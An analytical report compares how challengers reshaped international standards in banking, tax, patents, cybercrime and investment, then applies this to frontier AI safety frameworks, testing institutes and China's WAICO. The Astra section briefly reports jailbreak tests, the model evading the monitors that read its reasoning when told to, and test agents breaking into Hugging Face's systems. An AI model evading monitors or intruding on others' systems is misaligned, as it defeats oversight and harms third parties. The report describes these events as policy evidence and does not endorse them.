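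The evidence that challengers need a rival forum is weak. The OECD test, the haven list and the patent rules all changed without one. In tax, challengers have had a rival forum since 2023, but the main concessions to poorer countries date from 2021, and the largest change since then exempted American companies. Challengers could still win more concessions through the UN talks before they end in 2027.

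These comparisons suggest that cost and market access largely determine how much of a standard the rule-takers adopt, but not whether its text changes. The clearest changes came when founders needed the challengers' consent for something else, such as the new trade round in 2001, or when the largest founder changed sides, as it did over the list of tax havens. Few states demanded a change when they could quietly leave out parts of a standard.

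### Power, crisis and moral argument

A simpler explanation, that the most powerful states get what they want, fits only some of the cases. Julia Morse, who co-developed the theory of contested multilateralism, makes a related argument in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). Drawing on bodies that govern aviation, nuclear energy, science and finance, she stresses leadership by states with the expertise to write standards and the market power to enforce them, most often the United States. American power explains much of what happened with the haven list, information exchange and the exemption from the minimum tax. It explains less about Doha, where the United States accepted a text that its drug companies strongly opposed. It also doesn't explain why the United States could halt part of the OECD's campaign in 2001 but could not persuade any country to follow it out of the UN tax talks in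 2025.

Crises are another possible explanation. Papaconstantinou and Pisani-Ferry (2021), in *New Rules for a New World*, compared nine fields of international cooperation, including banking and tax. They attribute the success of information exchange to governments' need for revenue after the financial crisis, public demand for fairer taxes, the simplicity of the problem, the United States' ability to impose change abroad, and the alignment of the G20's interests. Crises also preceded Basel III and the Doha Declaration. But the 2008 crisis led founders to tighten rules on banks and tax havens, while the AIDS epidemic led them to relax their reading of the rules on patents. Covid affected rich and poor countries alike, yet it produced a narrower concession than AIDS had. Crises seem to explain when founders act better than they explain what founders decide.

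Moral arguments had the most effect when the founders were not following their own principles. Swiss bank secrecy gave the havens a strong case for equal treatment, and the American threat to override Bayer's patent weakened the American position at Doha. The moral case for a Covid waiver was at least as strong as the one at Doha, but the waiver's opponents had a practical reply about factories and know-how, and they were not asking for a waiver themselves.

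### Which predictions held

| Theory | What fits | What does not fit, or remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Market pull (Simmons) | States with more foreign business at stake adopted more of Basel | Outside finance, challengers did organise a rival negotiation, on tax |
| Great-power agreement (Drezner) | The haven list faltered when the United States changed its position, and information exchange spread when the largest economies agreed | The UN tax talks went ahead although the United States and EU members had voted against them |
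| Go-it-alone power (Gruber) | Low-tax states joined the Inclusive Framework and won little | The theory has less to offer where founders need outsiders |
| Contested multilateralism (Morse and Keohane) | Challengers dissatisfied with the OECD turned to the UN | Challengers with no rival forum won the Doha Declaration |
| Costly signals (Faude and Parizek) | The UN talks have made tax cooperation more contentious | The OECD has not yet accommodated the challengers |
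| Political affinity (Davis) | The Basel Committee kept most of its approach after it enlarged | It admitted China along with American allies |

Gruber's theory has the best record, partly because it predicts the most common result, in which outsiders comply and win little. Its main gap is the Doha case, where the founders needed the outsiders. Morse and Keohane could reasonably reply that the ability to block a trade round is itself an outside option, but that would make their theory harder to refute, because almost any source of leverage would then count as one.

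### Cybercrime: a rival treaty with much the same content

The Budapest Convention requires its parties to outlaw hacking and related crimes and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, wrote it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and the Council opened it for signature in 2001. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) reports that most other countries can join only if every existing party consents, and that some governments in poorer countries see the treaty as "in name and spirit a European convention". China and India did not join. Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, helped to prepare the treaty but never signed it.

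Russia later proposed a UN treaty instead, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to negotiate one, over American and European opposition. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, not including the United States, but only three of the 40 ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. The Budapest Convention had 82 parties by May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026).

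The challengers got a UN treaty but changed little of the content. Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024) lists offences and investigative powers in the UN text that are nearly identical to those in the Budapest Convention. The UN text adds a few offences, such as sharing intimate images without consent, and leaves out Budapest's newest tools for obtaining evidence across borders. Alexander Seger, a former Council of Europe official who worked on the Budapest Convention, writes in Just Security that negotiators rejected most of Russia's proposals. He is not neutral, but his account fits Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, which reports that Russia plans to ratify the treaty only with reservations. In the final session, Iran, with Russian support, forced seven votes on removing human rights safeguards, and only about twenty states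 voted in favour each time. Most of the 79 governments that wanted a UN treaty evidently did not want it to differ much from the Budapest Convention.

The result does not yet meet the test for fragmentation, although an article on the legal site Lawfare calls it that and traces it to states' concerns about sovereignty. It falls short because the UN treaty is not in force and a state can comply with both texts. Western governments opposed the UN negotiations but took part once they had lost the vote, which is probably why the texts are compatible. EU members are doing the same in the UN tax talks, though the United States is not.

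The cybercrime rules could still split. Governments meet in January 2027 to discuss an additional protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Russia has proposed offences including extremism and public disorder, and that China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. The EU, Britain and Norway have urged restraint. If many states adopted such offences while others refused to help investigate them, the two groups would have incompatible rules.

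The cybercrime case supports the finding that united founders can preserve a standard's content, but it does not fit the finding on partial adoption. By December 2025 the Council of Europe counted 134 states with criminal laws in line with the Budapest Convention, far more than had joined it. In banking, the freedom to copy only the useful parts of a standard seems to have removed the reason to build a rival. The same freedom did not remove that reason in cybercrime, probably because a country can make its banks safer by copying a capital rule but cannot obtain evidence from abroad by copying a criminal law. Russia took part in drafting the convention and later challenged it, so including a state in the drafting does not prevent a later challenge.

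The challenge may even have helped the older Budapest Convention, which more than ten countries, including Brazil and Nigeria, joined during the UN talks. Some may have wanted the benefits of the existing system without waiting for the new one, although the Council of Europe was also encouraging countries to join.

### Investment: a standard that its founders abandoned

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) failed before outsiders had to decide whether to accept it. OECD governments began negotiating binding rules on the treatment of foreign investors in May 1995 and intended to let any willing country join. *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Jackson, 1999) describes growing divisions among these governments. EU members wanted to keep favouring one another's investors, Canada and France wanted to exempt culture, and the United States disagreed with Canada and the EU about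 American sanctions on foreigners who used property confiscated by Cuba. Campaigners organising across borders online argued that the agreement would let companies challenge environmental and labour laws.

The OECD's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1998), a report by the chairman of the talks, announced "significant progress" in April 1998, the same month that governments suspended negotiations for six months. France withdrew in October, and the OECD announced on 3 December that the talks had ended. No state ever became a party to the agreement. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, gives weight to both the governments' disagreements and public opposition, though he thinks the critics misunderstood some of what the agreement would have done.

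This supports the finding that a split among founders does the most damage when a standard still needs their joint action. Developing countries had no vote in the talks, but their absence gave France an argument for leaving. The French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, said new talks should take place at the WTO and include "all the players, notably developing countries", according to European Sources Online. Canada and some EU members had also favoured a move to the WTO. American negotiators opposed the move because it would have reopened what they had already agreed.

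None of the six conditions covers opposition from citizens and legislators inside the founding countries, which helped to stop the MAI and played a smaller part in the American retreat over tax havens. TRIPS was less vulnerable to such opposition because governments had tied patent rules to a much larger trade agreement that many domestic industries wanted. The MAI was a separate agreement, so governments could abandon it without losing anything else.

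### What the comparison cannot settle

Even if each of the six conditions had only two values, there would be 64 combinations, and eight episodes can cover at most eight of them. The episodes are also not independent, because the two pillars are halves of one deal and the African Group's challenge at the UN grew out of years of dissatisfaction with the OECD. Even the two most similar episodes, the haven list and information exchange, differ in several conditions, and the financial crisis came between them. The order of events can therefore rule out some explanations, but it cannot show how much each of the others mattered.

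Classifying the outcomes also takes judgement. A reader who thinks the Basel Committee dropped the OECD test for its own reasons, and who gives the Bush administration all the credit for the change to the haven list, would count neither as a win for challengers. Only the patents case would then support the claim that challengers can win without a rival forum. Papaconstantinou and Pisani-Ferry describe their ratings as a "subjective assessment", and their verdict on tax shows the risk of judging early. In September 2021 they called tax coordination an unlikely success, while warning that much remained to be done. The first pillar has since stalled, and the United States has won its exemption from much of the minimum tax.

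The choice of cases also affects the result. Basel, TRIPS and the OECD tax rules are well known because they spread, while most drafts that failed, as the MAI did, have received less study. Including more failed drafts would probably make disagreement among founders look more important.

Some challenges leave no record. A government that fears retaliation may never put its demand in writing, and founders may soften a draft because they expect objections. A low-tax island that decided in 2021 that opposing the minimum tax was too risky would look the same in this comparison as one that welcomed the tax.

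## Frontier AI safety rules: who wrote them and who was left out

Drug companies helped write TRIPS, but governments negotiated and signed it. In frontier AI, companies wrote the first rules alone, and governments later adopted parts of them. Anthropic, an American AI developer, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

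### One framework in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create a new kind of threat. Both thresholds still appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

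In 2026 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe how the company applied the framework.

| Part | The framework's rule for a Critical cyber model | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal | Said on 7 August that it could not rule this out, and on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold |
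| Test | Evaluations during development and before release | Ran automated benchmarks, and had experts test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system |
| Safeguard | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Paused some work, isolated its test systems, monitored the model and trained it to refuse more requests |
| Decision | An internal safety group recommends, management decides and a board committee oversees | Released Astra on 3 September, but limited its strongest cyber features to a small group of testers |

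OpenAI combined test results with its experts' findings to decide whether Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also had to decide for itself what counted as "many" systems.

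The safeguards also required judgement. In a test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other filters may catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a change for the worse, in that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

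OpenAI had some room to interpret the rule about halting development. In August it paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, but continued some training and testing. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. The run restarted ten days later. OpenAI may have kept to its rule, since it concluded that Astra was Critical only once it also considered the safeguards sufficient, but it made both judgements itself.

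Outsiders had some part in the process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four private groups, including Apollo, that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The framework gives none of these bodies, nor any government, a vote on release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

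The framework also lists whom OpenAI may consult when it chooses which risks to track: academics, independent experts, industry bodies, and "the U.S. government and its partners". States not on that list have reason to care which risks OpenAI chooses. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Rwanda's economy produces less than $20 billion a year, so a cyberattack could cost it a full year of output without reaching the financial threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller harms, but the framework's strictest rules do not apply to those harms.

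### From company promises to law

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul. The signatories included China's Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The companies set their own thresholds, and the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

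Lawmakers then made parts of this approach compulsory.

| Instrument | Legal status | Main demand on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Publish a framework and act on its thresholds |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | Write a safety framework, apply it and keep it up to date |
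| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |

The state laws may be less secure than the European one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

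The laws also apply to different sets of models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's threshold is ten times higher. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but outside California's law.

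These amounts of computing determine which developers have duties, but neither law sets the level of danger at which a developer must stop. California leaves that to the developer's own framework and can fine a large developer for not following it. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

Companies often make such changes. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows a complete rewrite in February 2026 and three more versions by the end of May. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is the fifth version of the year. Many of the changes were minor, but in May the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind has also revised its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a new threshold for harmful manipulation, and in April 2026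 the company added a lower tier of thresholds to spot less extreme risks sooner.

Frequent revision is well justified because the models change quickly and a threshold can turn out to be badly worded. GovAI defends Anthropic's February rewrite, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. But an AI company can change its framework alone, whereas the Basel Committee needs its members' consensus to change a standard. A foreign regulator that copied Anthropic's thresholds into law in March 2026 would have had an outdated text by June.

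### The institutes' network

Governments have had more influence over how to test models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published in July 2026, lists the same ten members.

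A related American group has also dropped "safety" from its name. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium's new aims include promoting American AI technology, though NIST is restarting the group's work on chemical and biological security.

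The network's members have discussed methods and tested models together. In the first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on a Meta model that anyone can download. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Kiswahili. Institutes can learn from such exercises whether they get the same result from the same test, but they learn less about the most capable models, which companies usually keep on their own servers.

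UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should state what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also say whether they measured a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks on its first attempt and 60% with better tools and ten attempts. If a company's threshold were 50%, the model would cross it only under the second method.

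Members and companies have not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. They also disagree about how much to publish, because detailed methods help other evaluators but can also help attackers. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as weapons data.

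In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to best practice, which builds on guidance from NIST. The guide is voluntary and public, so countries outside the network can use it, but they still need skilled staff and access to the models. They also have no say in the next guide, which will concentrate on AI agents. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's view that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

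### How many states are outside

The best-known count of excluded states is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The report examined seven AI initiatives from outside the United Nations, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the 2023 Bletchley Park and 2024 Seoul AI summits. Of the 193 UN member states, 118 were party to none of the seven, and only the G7 countries were party to all of them.

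| UN regional group | States party to none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

UN News (2025) was still citing the totals a year later. They are a rough guide to exclusion from frontier safety rules, because several of the seven initiatives concern AI in general. The count also overstates exclusion by omitting the work of UN bodies, such as the AI ethics recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. It overstates some states' influence as well. Italy and Japan are party to all seven initiatives, but that gave them no vote on OpenAI's thresholds.

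The larger emerging economies are partly included in AI rule-making. China, India, Brazil and South Africa all belong to the G20, which adopted AI principles in 2019, but their standing differs in the bodies closest to frontier safety.

| | OECD AI principles | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | Yes | No | No |
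| India | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| African states | Egypt | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Kenya |

Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* does not treat the UN count as a bad sign. It argues that the G7 countries have the most urgent need to act because AI is most advanced there, and that small groups of similar governments can move faster than a larger body. This is a reasonable explanation of why those countries went first, but a weaker defence of keeping the group small once people everywhere use the models.

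Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that poorer countries should help create agreements, not just sign them afterwards. But their own evidence suggests that helping to draft an agreement may not be enough to win a state's support. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none of them had signed it by July 2025. Some excluded states can also turn to other forums, including a UN dialogue on AI governance and the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Ethiopia and 28 other countries founded in July 2026 (Xinhua, *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership*, 2026).

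### China's own frameworks

China is outside the institutes' network but has produced frameworks of its own. A national standards committee published an official AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, which Okolo and Raji describe as a set of principles and a classification of risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework much closer to the American ones.

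Under the Shanghai framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, much like a model at OpenAI's High level. If it crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development or deployment, which resembles OpenAI's rule for the Critical level. Both frameworks cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The main difference is that OpenAI makes promises about its own models, while the Shanghai framework recommends a method to developers in general. A company could follow both by applying the stricter rule in each case, so having two frameworks does not count as fragmentation here.

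### Four layers of rules

The rules consist of four layers, which could have different outcomes because different people control them.

| Layer | Who decides | Where a state outside the founding group stands |
|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | Each developer | It can read them, but cannot stop a change |
| Testing methods | Companies, government institutes and private evaluators | It can copy published methods, but may have no access to the models |
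| Release and access | Each developer, within the law | It depends on the developer's choice of customers |
| Legal reporting duties | The EU, California and New York | It can pass a similar law, but may lack the power to enforce it |

Exclusion from early access may cause the most immediate harm. OpenAI says defenders should be able to find software flaws before attackers do, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the strongest features at first. OpenAI planned to extend them later through a programme for defensive work. Limiting access is reasonable on safety grounds because the same features could help attackers. But an African central bank outside the first group would have to wait, even if it agreed with every threshold in the framework.

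Legal reporting duties can also leave foreign governments uninformed. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and does not require the state to share them with foreign governments. If a model caused serious harm in Kenya, California officials could therefore receive the developer's report before Kenyan officials did.

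## How excluded states have responded to frontier AI rules so far

Excluded states have so far done little to contest the safety rules themselves. At the United Nations in July 2026, developing countries asked mainly for access to AI and the capacity to use and govern it, not for different thresholds or tests. Some states have also joined a rival organisation, looked for models the US government cannot switch off, or sought a place in an American-led group.

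### A rival organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced membership before the day of the signing.

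The table takes 28 names from *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026), Pakistan from Xinhua, and eight later signatories from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
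| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization by 9 November 2026 (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The first 37 did not include India, Nigeria, Mexico or any EU member. Thailand was also absent, although its prime minister attended the Shanghai conference that followed the signing (Jiemian, 2026, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Most of the states with the least say in AI rules have also stayed out. In 2024 the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries were in none of seven AI initiatives,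 and at least 80 of them had not joined the organization by November 2026.

A state can join WAICO without rejecting the founders' rules. Kenya also belongs to the institutes' network, and Brazil adheres to the OECD's AI principles. Kazakhstan is a member of Pax Silica, an American-led group on semiconductors and AI supply chains. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, said WAICO and Pax Silica were "not necessarily at odds".

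WAICO seems to have little power over its members. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, describe it as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and report that membership will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development or affect its work with others. WAICO's three priorities are to train people and share technology with developing countries, to match countries that have AI resources with those that need them, and to support the UN's role in AI governance. On this description, WAICO could not order a developer in a member country to hold back a dangerous model.

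RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. This function is the most likely to lead to a challenge to the founders' evaluation norms, because members could agree on tests that compete with those of the institutes' network. In November, however, the foreign ministry was still promising to bring the organisation into operation, and China had become the first member to ratify the agreement.

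China has made the most specific promises, and it could keep them without WAICO. According to Starr, China has offered 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres in several regions, and wider access to its weather-warning platform. If China divided the training places equally among the other 37 members, each would receive about 27 a year. That would help a small regulator, but it would not give a country the staff to evaluate frontier models on its own.

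Experts outside China disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China will use it to make its approach to AI governance seem normal. He points out that institutions gain influence by training officials and setting technical standards, even if they never replace existing forums. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through Chinese infrastructure and models rather than through documents.

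Blablová's reading fits the evidence better for now, because WAICO has published priorities but no standards, and little is known about its funding. Caster's concern is longer-term, and the organisation is too new to test it. Members also want different things. Indonesia's deputy communications minister stresses technology transfer, while Russia's deputy prime minister hopes to promote Russian AI abroad. Simmons's theory would predict such differences. Only four of the 29 original members (China, Malaysia, Brazil and Russia) appear in the top 30 of the Global AI Index that Starr cites, so most members have more experience using AI than developing it.

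### What states asked for at the United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms of two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries. By either count, the Dialogue included far more governments than the institutes' ten-member network does.

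The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, spoke jointly with China. Uruguay's delegation read out their *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and makes four main requests.

| Request | What it would involve | Possible effect on frontier safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent capacity-building | Support for universities, research centres and regulators, with technology transfer and fair access to data and infrastructure | Indirect: more regulators could learn to test models |
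| Money | Voluntary funding to build infrastructure, skills and institutions | Indirect: it could pay for such training |
| A more practical Dialogue | Partnerships, shared knowledge and better access to the UN's experts | Little, unless the partnerships include model testing |
| Coherence across the UN | The panel, the Dialogue and UN agencies would reinforce one another's work | Indirect: the panel's findings could draw attention to gaps in the rules |

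None of the four requests is for a company to change a threshold or an institute to change a test. The statement supports safe and secure AI, transparency and human oversight, but adds that these principles need "concrete support" so that all countries can carry them out. It also says that governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable shape it. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) similarly objects to leaving decisions to "a handful of large economies" and warns that developing countries may come to depend on foreign AI systems, including some trained on their own national data.

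In its statement, the G77 objects to who sets the agenda, much as the African Group did with the OECD. But the African Group also proposed a tax convention, while the G77 has proposed no alternative safety standard, so its statement does not amount to a challenge to the frontier rules.

The G77's silence on thresholds is weak evidence of what individual members want, because a joint statement can leave out whatever they disagree about. EJIL: Talk! notes that the joint statement never mentions human rights, although Uruguay's national statement did. China also has leading developers and may not share the interests of the group's poorer members. But EJIL: Talk! examined other governments' statements too, and found that the recurring theme was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. The statements contained very little about where states might deal with AI's risks to peace and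 security. States could have raised these risks, because the proposed themes of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* included safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

These governments may have been silent because thresholds place almost no burden on them. A Basel rule can determine how much capital a bank in Nairobi must hold, while OpenAI's framework imposes duties only on OpenAI. Governments may also lack the staff to run the tests, which would make the tests hard to criticise. If the light burden is the main reason, governments will continue to ignore thresholds even after their regulators become more expert, but if the main reason is a lack of expertise, the capacity that the G77 requested could lead to more objections later. The G77's statement gives some support to the second explanation, because in it the group predicted that the next divide will be about the capacity to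 "develop", "govern" and "adapt" technology, not just to use it.

Attending the talks is also a burden for poorer states. In April the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could send representatives to Geneva.

The UN process has produced a scientific panel, a preliminary report and a regular meeting, with the next one in New York in May 2027. According to the G77, the panel's report confirmed that AI models, computing power, data and expertise remain highly concentrated. The G77 expects the panel to supply evidence, governments to give political direction, and the UN system to turn both into practical help. This arrangement could influence what governments demand, but it gives them no authority over a company's decision to release a model, and the requests for money and technology have not yet been met.

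### The June shutdown and the search for substitutes

In June 2026, foreign users learned that they could lose access to a leading model whatever their own governments' safety rules were. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives the sequence:

1. In mid-June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards.
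2. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company soon suspended both models for everyone.
3. In the week before the reversal, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again.
4. On 30 June the government relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable. Mythos also became available again to its approved users.

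The order was an export control, not a safety standard. It distinguished between users by nationality and set no test that a model or a foreign government could pass. A Kenyan bank using Fable to check its software for flaws would have lost the model for about two weeks, even if Kenya had copied every American safety rule into law. An American bank would have lost Fable too, but might have been among the companies that got Mythos back early.

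Simmons and Gruber expect the threat of exclusion to push states towards a club's rules. The June episode gave foreign governments a reason to look for other suppliers, but no new reason to adopt American frameworks.

In India it added to a debate about whether the country should build its own models. Doing so would give India more control over access, but training a frontier model is expensive. Rival Asian products are a cheaper substitute. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who also contributed to the CEIAS discussion, notes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. She thinks Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed that Chinese systems can come close to frontier quality at a fraction of Western list prices.

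A foreign government cannot easily withdraw an AI model that a user has already downloaded. This makes the developer a rival supplier in the earlier model of a state's choice. García Herrero doubts that Chinese developers can easily keep supplying such AI models, because fierce price competition leaves them little profit to fund the next generation.

Substitutes can also carry more risk. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. When users download a model and run it themselves, they also avoid the controls a developer applies on its own servers, such as monitoring for misuse. A country that switches to avoid another shutdown could therefore get a more dependable supply but weaker safeguards. Blablová adds that abrupt changes in American policy may make China look like the steadier partner. Bove gives no figures for how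 many users moved.

The clearest change after the shutdown was in the United States. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. As of 30 June, the score was still only planned. Anthropic hopes this work will begin a "template for effective global coordination". If it does, American companies and one government will have written another evaluation norm, partly in response to an order that shut foreigners out.

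Access can widen without any change in the rules. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, was at first outside the group with access but gained it in September 2026. Because the EU is itself a founder, this is limited evidence about what a smaller state could obtain. Access also gave the agency no say in deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Bargains among the strong

China can deal with the United States directly, an option most excluded states lack. The two governments have had a channel on AI since September 2026. In principle, they could use it to agree on limits that matter everywhere, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. But other states have no part in the channel, so any resulting rules would be a new club standard with only two founders. The channel is also not yet an agreement on what to test or when to stop.

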